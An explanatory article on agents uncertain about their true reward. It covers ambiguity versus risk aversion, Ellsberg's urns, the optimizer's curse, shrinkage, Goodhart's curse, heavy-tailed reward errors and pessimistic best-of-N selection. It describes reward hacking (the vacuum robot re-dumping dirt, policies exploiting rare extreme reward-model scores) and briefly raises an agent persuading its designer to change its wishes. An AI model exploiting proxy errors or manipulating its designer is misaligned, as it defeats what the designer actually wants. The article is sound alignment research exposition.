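# Ambiguity aversion about the true reward and risk aversion about outcomes

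## Two kinds of uncertainty in one decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, observes its surroundings and learns to act so as to collect numerical rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation the agent can reach, or to each action it can take there. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Because the world is partly random, the same policy can bring different returns on different runs, so agents usually compare policies by *expected return*, the average over all possible runs.

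All of this assumes the reward function is correct. In practice a person writes it down or trains it from data, and can get it wrong. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up some dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The designer wanted a clean floor but wrote down a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that correlated with clean floors in the cases the designer had considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

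An agent of this sort is unsure of its own objective and, like any other agent, unsure what will happen when it acts. It can be cautious about either uncertainty, both, or neither, and these attitudes lead to different choices even in very small decisions.

### From a designed reward to a posterior

Write $w$ for a *reward hypothesis*, one candidate for the reward function the designer really intends, and $V_w(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $w$ is true. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' theorem when evidence $D$ comes in:

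$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The result is the *posterior over rewards*, or $p(w)$ for short once the evidence is in.

Most of the difficulty is in $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of this evidence if $w$ were the true reward. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from an expert's demonstrations using the standard model, in which the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_w(s,a)}$. Here $Q_w(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. When the evidence is a proxy reward, the agent needs a model of the designer instead. Roughly, the model is that designers tend to write down proxies that lead to good behaviour, as judged by $w$, in the environments they have in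 mind.

Such a posterior usually stays spread out, partly because demonstrations are few. More demonstrations would help with that, but Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. For example, if the vacuum robot can't empty its bag, a reward for collecting dirt and a reward for clean floors lead to exactly the same behaviour, so more demonstrations with that robot can't distinguish them. That takes a different kind of evidence, such as asking the designer or observing a robot that can dump its dirt.

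The same problem arises when language models judge other models' answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a judge as a reward function that is only approximately correct, and represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over reward functions.

Doubt about $w$ is *epistemic uncertainty*. It comes from lack of knowledge, and the right evidence could reduce it. *Outcome risk* (aleatoric uncertainty) is uncertainty about what will happen when the agent knows the probabilities, as with a fair coin toss. It would remain even if the designer had given the agent the exact reward function.

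### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Economists call an agent *risk averse* about outcomes if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with known probabilities and the same average. In the usual model, the agent maximises the average of a utility function $u$ over outcomes, whereas a risk-neutral agent maximises the average outcome. If $u$ is concave, meaning it flattens as amounts grow, a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away, so the agent prefers the sure amount.

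The *certainty equivalent* measures how much they lose. It is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For a gamble $X$, it is the number $c$ that solves $u(c) = \mathbb{E}[u(X)]$. If $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and a fair coin pays 10 or 0, the average utility is $(\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{0})/2 \approx 1.58$, and the sure amount with that utility is $1.58^2 \approx 2.5$. This agent would therefore trade the gamble, which pays 5 on average, for any sure amount above 2.5, while a risk-neutral agent, whose $u$ is a straight line, would require at least 5. A more sharply curved $u$ lowers the certainty equivalent further. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a paper on artificial agents with different attitudes to uncertainty, also describes risk in terms of the curvature of the utility function.

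### Ellsberg's urns

Curvature cannot explain every kind of caution. In the classic demonstration, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. Drawing the winning colour pays \$100, and drawing the other colour pays nothing.

Within either urn, people typically did not care which colour they bet on. But most preferred to draw from Urn II when red was the winning colour, and most also preferred Urn II when it was black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have to be more probable in Urn II than in Urn I. That is impossible, because the two probabilities add up to 1 within each urn, so adding the two inequalities would give $1 > 1$.

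Ellsberg also had a version with a single urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. It offers four bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | \$100 | \$0 | \$0 |
| II | \$0 | \$100 | \$0 |
| III | \$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| IV | \$0 | \$100 | \$100 |

People very often choose I over II and IV over III. Give \$100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Choosing I over II then requires $p_{red} > p_{black}$. Choosing IV over III requires $p_{black} + p_{yellow} > p_{red} + p_{yellow}$, which simplifies to $p_{black} > p_{red}$, so again no probabilities fit both choices. Risk aversion cannot explain this pattern, because there are only two prizes and any utility function $u$ that ranks \$100 above nothing gives the same two inequalities.

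The chance of winning is known to be 1/3 for bet I and 2/3 for bet IV. It could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and anything from 1/3 to 1 for bet III. *Ambiguity aversion* is the preference for options whose expected value is known over options whose expected value depends on an unsettled hypothesis.

The usual choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Bets I and II pay the same if yellow comes up, and so do III and IV, so under this principle the yellow column should not affect either choice. Savage meant the axioms as standards for a reasonable person, so Ellsberg cared most about people who broke them, thought it over, and still wanted to keep their choices. Several decision theorists did, including Savage himself. This was thin evidence about people in general, because Ellsberg gathered the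 answers informally, a minority preferred the unknown urn, and some respondents, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, stuck to the axioms. But an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman supported the finding, and laboratory studies over the next two decades found the pattern to be frequent and systematic. These studies don't settle whether the pattern is *reasonable*, which is the question that matters to someone building an agent.

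### Steady, Coin and Bet on intent

Both kinds of caution can apply to one small decision. For example, an office robot has an hour to spend on a desk covered in papers. Its posterior gives probability 1/2 to $w_1$, under which the designer wants the papers sorted by date, and 1/2 to $w_2$, under which the designer wants them sorted by subject. The robot has three options.

- *Steady*: dust the desk. This is worth 4 under both hypotheses.
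- *Coin*: feed the papers through an unreliable scanner, which either copies the lot or jams, with equal chances. This is worth 10 or 0, and the odds are the same under both hypotheses.
- *Bet on intent*: file the papers by date. This is worth 10 if $w_1$ is true and 0 if $w_2$ is true.

With Bet on intent, the papers will certainly end up in order of date. The only uncertainty is how much that is worth.

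A neutral agent maximises $\sum_w p(w) V_w(\pi)$ and values the options at 4, 5 and 5. A worst-case agent averages over the scanner's behaviour and then takes the value under the least favourable hypothesis, $\min_w V_w(\pi)$, which gives 4, 5 and 0. An agent with square-root utility over outcomes ignores where the uncertainty comes from, so it treats Coin and Bet on intent as the same gamble, an even chance of 10 or 0. Its certainty equivalents are 4, 2.5 and 2.5.

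An agent can also apply the square root later. It first computes the expected return under each hypothesis and applies a concave function $\varphi$ only to that, so it maximises $\sum_w p(w)\,\varphi(V_w(\pi))$, which economists call the smooth ambiguity model. Coin has an expected return of 5 under every hypothesis, so its certainty equivalent is also 5. Bet on intent has an expected return of 10 or 0, depending on the hypothesis, and with $\varphi(x) = \sqrt{x}$ its certainty equivalent drops to 2.5. The two square-root agents use the same function and posterior, and differ only in whether they average over the scanner before or after taking the root.

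An agent can be cautious on both counts as well, for example by taking square-root utility over outcomes and then the worst hypothesis.

| How the agent values an option | Cautious about | Steady | Coin | Bet on intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Neither | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Square root of each outcome | Outcomes | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Worst hypothesis | True reward | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Square root of each hypothesis's expected return | True reward | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
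| Square root of each outcome, then worst hypothesis | Both | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each attitude produces a different ranking. The neutral agent ranks Coin and Bet on intent equal first and Steady last. An agent cautious only about outcomes ranks Steady first and the other two equal second. An agent cautious only about the true reward ranks Coin first, Steady second and Bet on intent last. An agent cautious about both ranks Steady first, Coin second and Bet on intent last.

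The two agents that are cautious only about the true reward agree on this order, but they disagree about how bad Bet on intent is, and that can lead them to different choices. Suppose the scanner is broken and dusting is worth only 1. The worst-case agent values Bet on intent at 0, so it dusts. The graded agent values it at 2.5, so it files the papers by date. The gap between their values widens as evidence for $w_1$ builds up. At $p(w_1) = 0.99$, the graded agent values Bet on intent at about 9.8, while the worst-case agent still values it at 0 because its rule doesn't use the probabilities.

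### The true reward as part of the state

In Ellsberg's examples, people are uncertain about a fact, the contents of an urn. The theory made for that kind of uncertainty also applies to a robot that does not know what its designer values, but the problem has to be set up differently.

Expected utility theory works with acts, states and outcomes. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the acts are taking the umbrella or leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes include being wet and being dry but stuck with an umbrella. A state is anything outside the decision-maker's control that influences the outcome. What the designer wants fits that definition, like the weather, provided that "outcome" covers how good the result is. The state is then a pair $(s, w)$, where $s$ is the physical situation and $w$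 is what the designer wants, for instance "papers on the desk, designer wants date order". Since $w$ is unknown, filing by date is a bet on it, much like a bet on the colour of a ball.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The game begins with a world state and a reward function drawn together from a distribution that both players know. The paper proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with a partly hidden state, and that the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of reward functions. With 100 world states and 5 possible reward functions, there are 500 hidden states. To act optimally, the robot needs only the current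 state and its current beliefs about the reward, not the rest of the history.

In their worked example, the human cares about paperclips and staples in some proportion, and the robot initially thinks every weight on paperclips between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In one version, the human makes two staples whenever the weight is below 1/3, so a robot that sees two staples rules out weights of 1/3 or more. If it then has to act with nothing more to learn, and maximises expected reward, it can behave as though the weight were 1/6, the average of the remaining values. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has the same structure. The game starts with a joint draw of the initial state and the reward parameters, and the assistant cannot observe the parameters. For a coding assistant, the parameters might be the tests that the finished program should pass.

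All this holds only if the agent cannot control the designer's wishes. The cooperative game meets this condition because its reward parameters stay fixed throughout. If the robot could persuade its designer to prefer date order, $w$ would no longer be a state in the required sense.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Even with $w$ in the state, the robot's doubt differs from the doubt about Urn I, because the robot has odds of 1/2 and 1/2 for its hypotheses and Ellsberg's respondents had none for the contents of that urn. Bet on intent is closer to a draw from an urn that somebody has filled with all red or all black balls, depending on a fair coin toss. Anyone who knows how the urn was filled knows that the chance of red is 1/2, as in Urn II, so many people would say that no ambiguity is left.

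A respondent can consider whether and how the experimenter rigged the urn, and so assign weights to the possible mixtures. Ellsberg granted, for the sake of argument, that people can always do this and combine the weights into one probability. But they must still judge how good the information behind the weights is. The weights already include anything that favours one hypothesis over another, so they cannot also include this judgment. Ambiguity is high when the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Seeing a sample of two or four balls from Urn I, half of them red, made people only a little less reluctant to bet on it.

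An agent with a single posterior could then be ambiguity averse for either of two reasons. One is that it might treat uncertainty about hypotheses differently from uncertainty about coins as a matter of principle, even when it trusts both sets of odds equally. The graded agent is built to do this. It lowers the value of Bet on intent to 2.5 and leaves Coin at 5, although both amount to an even chance of 10. Ellsberg's urns offer little direct support for this kind of aversion, since nobody gave his respondents trustworthy odds for the unknown mixture.

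Alternatively, the agent might distrust the posterior itself, which seems the better reason for ambiguity aversion in agents that learn their rewards. When such an agent calculates a probability of 1/2, that number deserves less trust than the 1/2 of a fair coin, because it depends on a prior and a model of how designers and experts go wrong that someone had to choose. In their work on designed rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues also note that an exact posterior is available only in a few special cases, and they approximate theirs with Gaussian distributions.

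This justification fits a little awkwardly with a single $p(w)$, though. If the concern is that the posterior may be wrong, it would be more natural to give the agent several distributions. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* describes agents that hold a set of prior beliefs and value each option by the least favourable one. A risk-neutral agent of this type maximises expected utility when it knows the odds, but chooses the option with known payoffs when it doesn't. As it learns what the unknown option contains, the ambiguity decreases until only ordinary risk remains.

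### A common scale for rewards

Every agent in the table compares a 10 under one hypothesis with a 0 under another, which requires more information than the hypotheses contain. An agent that maximises a reward function would make the same choices if the function were multiplied by a positive number, or if the same constant were added to the return of every option, so $w_2$ has many equivalent versions. Boutilier (2003), in work on decisions under uncertainty about a user's utility function, pointed out that averages over possible utility functions depend on which version of each one is used.

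In the office robot example, multiplying all the rewards under $w_2$ by 3 would not change the choices of a designer who holds $w_2$. But it changes the neutral agent's values to 8 for Steady, 10 for Coin and 5 for Bet on intent, which falls from joint first to last. If we instead add 6 to every return under $w_2$, the neutral agent's values become 7, 8 and 8, and its ranking stays the same. The worst-case agent's values become 4, 5 and 6, so its favourite is now Bet on intent, which it previously valued at 0. The graded agent also switches to Bet on intent, with values of about 6.7, 7.7 and 7.9.

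An ambiguity-averse agent's choices therefore depend on where the zero point is set, unlike the neutral agent's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met this problem when they planned cautiously with inferred rewards. They observe that rewards are relative and need a reference point. One of their solutions is to give the starting state the same value under every hypothesis.

Demonstrations don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. In the model that Bajgar and colleagues use, adding a constant to the value of every action leaves the probability of the expert's behaviour unchanged. Demonstrations hardly determine the unit either, because only the product of $\beta$ and $Q_w$ enters the formula, so large rewards with an erratic expert look the same as small rewards with a reliable one. The zero point and the unit have to come from the prior or from a decision by whoever builds the agent.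 The office robot's numbers make sense only if 0 means "no better than leaving the desk alone" under both hypotheses, and if a point is worth as much to a designer who wants the papers in date order as to one who wants them sorted by subject.

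## The case for neutrality: a correct average is already cautious

The neutral agent judges actions by their average reward across its reward hypotheses. Bayesians argue that a correct average already contains all the caution the evidence supports, even when the designer may well have written down the wrong reward. Suppose the office robot could also shred the oldest papers. Shredding is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −2,000 with probability 0.01, the chance that one of the papers is a contract the designer needs. The average is 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, so the neutral robot doesn't shred them, and it needs no aversion to reach that decision as long as its posterior includes the possibility of the contract.

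### Planning with the mean reward

Averaging over hypotheses is no harder than planning with a single reward function. Let $R_w(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $w$ is true, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor on later rewards. Then

$$\sum_w p(w)V_w(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

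where $\bar R(s,a)=\sum_w p(w)R_w(s,a)$ is the mean reward. The last step only swaps the order of two averages, which is allowed because the designer's wishes have no effect on how the physical world responds to an action. So the agent can average the reward functions once and give the result to any ordinary planner. The robot that acted as though the weight on paperclips were 1/6 was doing this.

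The equivalence holds as long as $p(w)$ stays fixed during the run. An agent that expects to learn more along the way has to update the mean as evidence comes in and account for the value of that evidence when it plans.

If the posterior is *well calibrated*, no other rule does better on average than neutrality. Calibrated means that, among all the cases in which the agent sees evidence $D$, each hypothesis $w$ is true with frequency $p(w \mid D)$. For any given $D$, the neutral agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest $\sum_w p(w \mid D)V_w(\pi)$, so no other policy has a higher expected value given that evidence. Since this is true for every $D$, it remains true after averaging over all the evidence the agent might have seen. Because the probabilities are calibrated, this overall expected value is also the average value designers get.

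The same policy also minimises expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return $V_w^*$ and the return the agent achieves, $V_w(\pi)$. This is because the expected gap is $\sum_w p(w)\,[V_w^* - V_w(\pi)]$, and its first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) calls methods that minimise this quantity "average-case". It contrasts them with methods that arbitrarily pick one reward function consistent with the demonstrations, and with methods that minimise the worst-case gap.

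Extra caution therefore lowers the average return. At $p(w_1) = 0.99$, a worst-case office robot still picks Coin, worth 5, over Bet on intent, worth 9.9 on average. Over many such desks, it would give up an average of 4.9 points per desk. If a designer thinks an occasional ruined desk is worse than the average suggests, then the returns under $w$ are wrong and should include the designer's attitude to risk.

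### The optimizer's curse

All of this assumes the agent has a posterior. Many systems have only a score for each option, such as the output of a trained reward model, and pick the option with the highest score. Even when every score is unbiased, the highest one tends to overestimate the true value of its option.

Suppose an agent must choose among three options that are all worth 0. Its estimate of each is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no single estimate is too high on average. But the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is above 0 unless all three are below 0, so seven times in eight it expects a gain that isn't there. The average of the highest of three such draws is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.85$, so on average the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 options, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How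 to Beat It* notes, the average disappointment grows to about 2, because more draws make an extreme error more likely.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They also simulated cases in which the true values differ, but a programming error made the disappointment look too small. The figures below are from their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), for three options with evenly spaced true values.

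| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

For a gap of 1, the original 2006 paper gave 0.22, less than half the correct figure. So the curse fades as the options move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 figure would imply, and it is still sizeable when the gap is as large as the noise.

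### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the true value and to combine it with a prior. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a score $x$ equals the true value $\mu$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(\mu \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

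The exponent is quadratic in $\mu$, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\mu-m)/\tau^2=(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid x]=m+k\,(x-m),\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is *shrinkage*. The agent keeps a fraction $k$ of the distance between the score and the prior mean, and $k$ falls as the noise grows.

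For example, let the prior mean be 0 and the prior variance 4. A precise option has a proxy score of 3 with noise variance 1, so $k = 4/5$ and the estimate is 2.4. A noisy option scores 5 with noise variance 12, so $k = 4/16$ and the estimate is 1.25. The precise option is therefore the better choice despite its lower score, even for an agent that only maximises expected return and has no aversion to ambiguity or risk.

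Shrinkage removes the curse because the shrunken estimate is correct on average given the scores, which the agent knows when it chooses. This average is over the true values that could have produced those scores. The raw score is unbiased over possible noise for a fixed true value, which the agent doesn't know. The scores already determine which option ranks highest, so learning which one does gives no further reason to lower its shrunken estimate.

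A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but it holds five fewer coins than the box labelled 50.

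An agent could have worked most of this out from the labels. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so real differences between the boxes account for only about 5. That makes $k$ about 0.07, and the 60 shrinks to about 49, just below the sure 50.

Here the prior comes from the data, an approach called hierarchical or multilevel modelling. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies a version of it to batches of experiments, where the most impressive result tends to be overstated. It places a normal prior on the true effects and adds a separate factor for each experiment, so that some estimates shrink more than others.

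### Telling shrinkage from aversion

Shrinkage and an ambiguity penalty look alike for scores above the prior mean, because both lower noisy scores more than precise ones. For scores below the prior mean, shrinkage raises the estimate while the penalty still lowers it. The table compares shrinkage, using the same prior as before, with a penalty that subtracts one standard deviation of the noise from the raw score.

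| Score | Noise variance | After shrinkage | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 1 | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| −3 | 12 | −0.75 | −6.5 |

Both methods prefer the precise 3 to the noisy 5, but they differ when a precise option and a noisy option both score −3. The shrinking agent takes the noisy one, because a bad score from an unreliable source is weak evidence that the option is bad, while the penalising agent takes the precise one. One can therefore test which kind of caution a system has by giving it a noisy score below the prior mean and checking whether its estimate is higher or lower than that score.

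A designer who shrinks an estimate and then subtracts a penalty to guard against overestimation corrects for the same error twice. The precise option's shrunken estimate of 2.4 already allows for the noise in its score, and options like this one are worth 2.4 on average. Its remaining uncertainty has a variance of $\tau^2\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2) = 0.8$, or a standard deviation of about 0.9. Subtracting that standard deviation lowers the estimate to 1.5, so an agent would choose a sure 2 over this option and lose 0.4 on average. A designer may still want aversion for reasons other than the optimizer's curse.

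### Is disappointment harmful?

One could object that the curse doesn't matter. An agent that expected 0.85 and got 0 may still have made the best choice it could, and designers care about results rather than the agent's expectations. An agent that can only compare options, and never predicts how good any of them will be, can't be disappointed, yet it would make the same choices as an agent that picks the highest score.

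This argument has a lot of merit, and the statistician Andrew Gelman takes a similar view in *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026). He considers many decisions, each between two options. He argues that it is sensible to pick the better-looking option every time, but a mistake to report the sum of the winning estimates as the value of the whole plan. The shrinkage formula supports the same choices when every option has the same prior and the same noise, because all the scores then shrink by the same factor and their order doesn't change.

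The objection fails when options differ in how noisy they are, as the coin boxes do, and when one alternative has a known value. If the agent choosing among three worthless options could also have a sure 0.5, it would reject the sure 0.5 whenever the highest of its three estimates came out above 0.5, which happens about two times in three. An agent that is unsure of its designer's intent is often in this position, because it usually has the option of doing nothing or repeating something it has done before, and the value of those options is fairly well known. The alternatives that score highest on a proxy reward tend to be unfamiliar, so their scores are also the noisiest.

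### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's curse* combines it with the optimizer's curse. If a proxy reward $U$ equals the true reward $V$ plus an error, a search for high $U$ is partly a search for large positive errors, and a wider search finds larger ones.

In principle a neutral agent is safe from this, because it maximises the expected value of $V$ given $U$ and has already subtracted the error it expects. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this guarantee fails when the agent's prior differs from the true distribution, and that a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose true values have variance 4 but the agent believes the variance is 36. It then shrinks the precise 3 only to 2.9 and the noisy 5 only to 3.75, so it again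 prefers the noisy option and expects three times the value it will get on average.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) generalises this worry. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier written that Bayesian reasoning defeats this form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim. Demski argues that somewhat-wrong reward functions are unsafe to optimise hard, and that a weighted mixture of them is just another somewhat-wrong reward function. This applies directly to the neutral agent, which is equivalent to a mean-reward planner and so optimises a single function, $\bar R$. The mixture may be closer to the truth than any single proxy, so that it can be optimised harder before it becomes unsafe, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree.

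The next difficulty is that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration. The usual guarantees require *realizability*, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Without it, an agent can repeatedly see that its estimates were too high and still not fully correct them. Realizability is a strong assumption because the world, which includes the designer, is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that fits inside the agent.

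Demski also argues that having the true reward in the mixture may not be enough. Suppose the true hypothesis has probability 0.4 and two false ones have 0.3 each. One option is worth 5 under all three hypotheses. Another is worth 9 under the two false ones and 0 under the true one, so its average is 5.4 and the neutral agent picks it. The designer gets nothing, even though the agent gave the true hypothesis more weight than either false one. If every return lies on the same bounded scale, a hypothesis needs a probability above 1/2 to guarantee it any influence.

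A Bayesian would reply that if 0.4 is calibrated, the designer gets 9 in six cases out of ten, and the average of 5.4 is better than 5. The example is a problem for neutrality only if the 0.4 is wrong or if 0 is too high a score for the bad outcome.

Stuart Armstrong, whose Bayesian proposal Demski was criticising, replied along the second line. He argued that people's values probably include steep losses when something important is entirely missing, and that the reward hypotheses should reflect this. If the risky option is worth −20 rather than 0 under the true hypothesis, its average drops to −2.6 and the neutral agent takes the safe 5. On realizability, Armstrong proposed defining the true reward as the output of a specified procedure for working out a person's preferences. This puts the true reward in the hypothesis set by construction, but the set has to be enormous. Demski agreed that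 extra information of this kind would reduce the problem but doubted it would remove it, partly because people may not have an exact utility function for the set to contain.

Trying to fix an untrustworthy prior by putting a prior on it leads to a regress, which *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, describes as a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent wants to maximise expected value under ideal beliefs but has only estimated beliefs, so it is maximising a proxy again. Adding a distribution over possible beliefs recreates the gap between ideal and estimated beliefs one level up. The group expects the first level of Bayesian reasoning to help, since it leaves a smaller gap, but suspects that further levels don't. A second level would improve the agent's estimates only if the agent had done the first level badly.

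This seems right, and it limits the case for neutrality without refuting it. The theorem about averages assumes a calibrated posterior, and nobody can guarantee that an agent's posterior is calibrated. But the regress alone doesn't favour ambiguity aversion either, because somebody also has to choose the set of hypotheses or the penalty size for a cautious rule. Demski suggests limiting how hard the agent optimises, for instance by *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from the top few per cent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one.

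### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal noise, a higher score always means a higher estimate, because $k$ is the same at every score. That depends on the noise being normal. Suppose instead that 99 scores in 100 have noise variance 1, and one in 100 is garbage, with noise variance 10,000. The prior still has mean 0 and variance 4. Bayes' theorem then gives these estimates:

| Score | Chance that the score is garbage | Expected true value |
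|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.3 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 0.01 |

Above a certain point, a higher score lowers the expected true value. A score of 10 is more likely to be a garbage reading than a true value of 10, which would be five standard deviations above the prior mean. The AI Safety Camp group found the same pattern in a smoother example, where each option's noise is normal but its standard deviation is itself random, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The expected true value rises with the score, peaks at fairly modest scores, and then falls back toward the prior mean. A neutral agent that knows this about its errors will avoid options with implausibly high scores.

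Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how much depends on the tails. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They then let an agent accept only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold $t$, and raise $t$ without limit. If $X$ is independent of $V$, somewhat more than heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, then

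$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

All that selection does no better than picking at random. But if the error is independent, its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as selection gets stronger.

They also proved that a standard safeguard fails in the heavy-tailed case. Developers who train language models against a learned reward often penalise the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence by very rarely producing an output with an extremely high score. Its average true reward can then be no better than the original model's.

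Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of heavy tails in the reward models they measured. A model with 7 billion parameters gave scores that were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. On 30,000 strings of random tokens the evidence was less clear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These were small models, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also concede that error and true value probably aren't independent in practice.

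Extreme scores are probably the hardest problem for the neutral position. The agent's estimate for a score of 30 depends almost entirely on what it believes about errors of that size, and it has seen very few of them. Demski makes the related point that an agent can learn to be calibrated about common scores but not about extremes it has rarely met. The neutral agent's caution about the highest-scoring options therefore comes from its prior, and those are the options where it has the least data to check that prior.

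### Pessimistic best-of-N selection

*Best-of-N* selection with language models is a practical example of the optimizer's curse. A model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Accuracy often rises with $N$ at first and then falls, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that get high scores.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. The method needs only one reward model, though disagreement among an ensemble of them could also supply a penalty. Yu and colleagues freeze the reward model's first ten layers and train a small second network to predict those layers' output on ordinary answers from the same language model. The second network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its squared prediction error $\alpha(y)$ measures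 how atypical an answer $y$ is. The system picks the answer with the highest $\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their theorem covers a simplified setting in which answers are vectors drawn from a normal distribution and the true reward is a linear function of a few trusted directions. The learned reward matches the true reward on those directions but can also depend on the other, irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant directions add as much variation to the scores as the trusted ones, plain best-of-N gets only about 71% of the best achievable true reward, however large $N$ is. With the penalty, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward stays below a bound that doesn't grow with $N$. Since the best achievable reward grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, the fraction lost goes to zero, and the advantage over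 plain best-of-N grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

The theorem doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, though. In this setting, plain best-of-N keeps improving as $N$ grows and stays a fixed fraction below the best. For accuracy to fall, the errors must be worse than independent normal ones, for example by having heavy tails or favouring bad answers.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers per question. The second network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard mostly tests other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$, in per cent.

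| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

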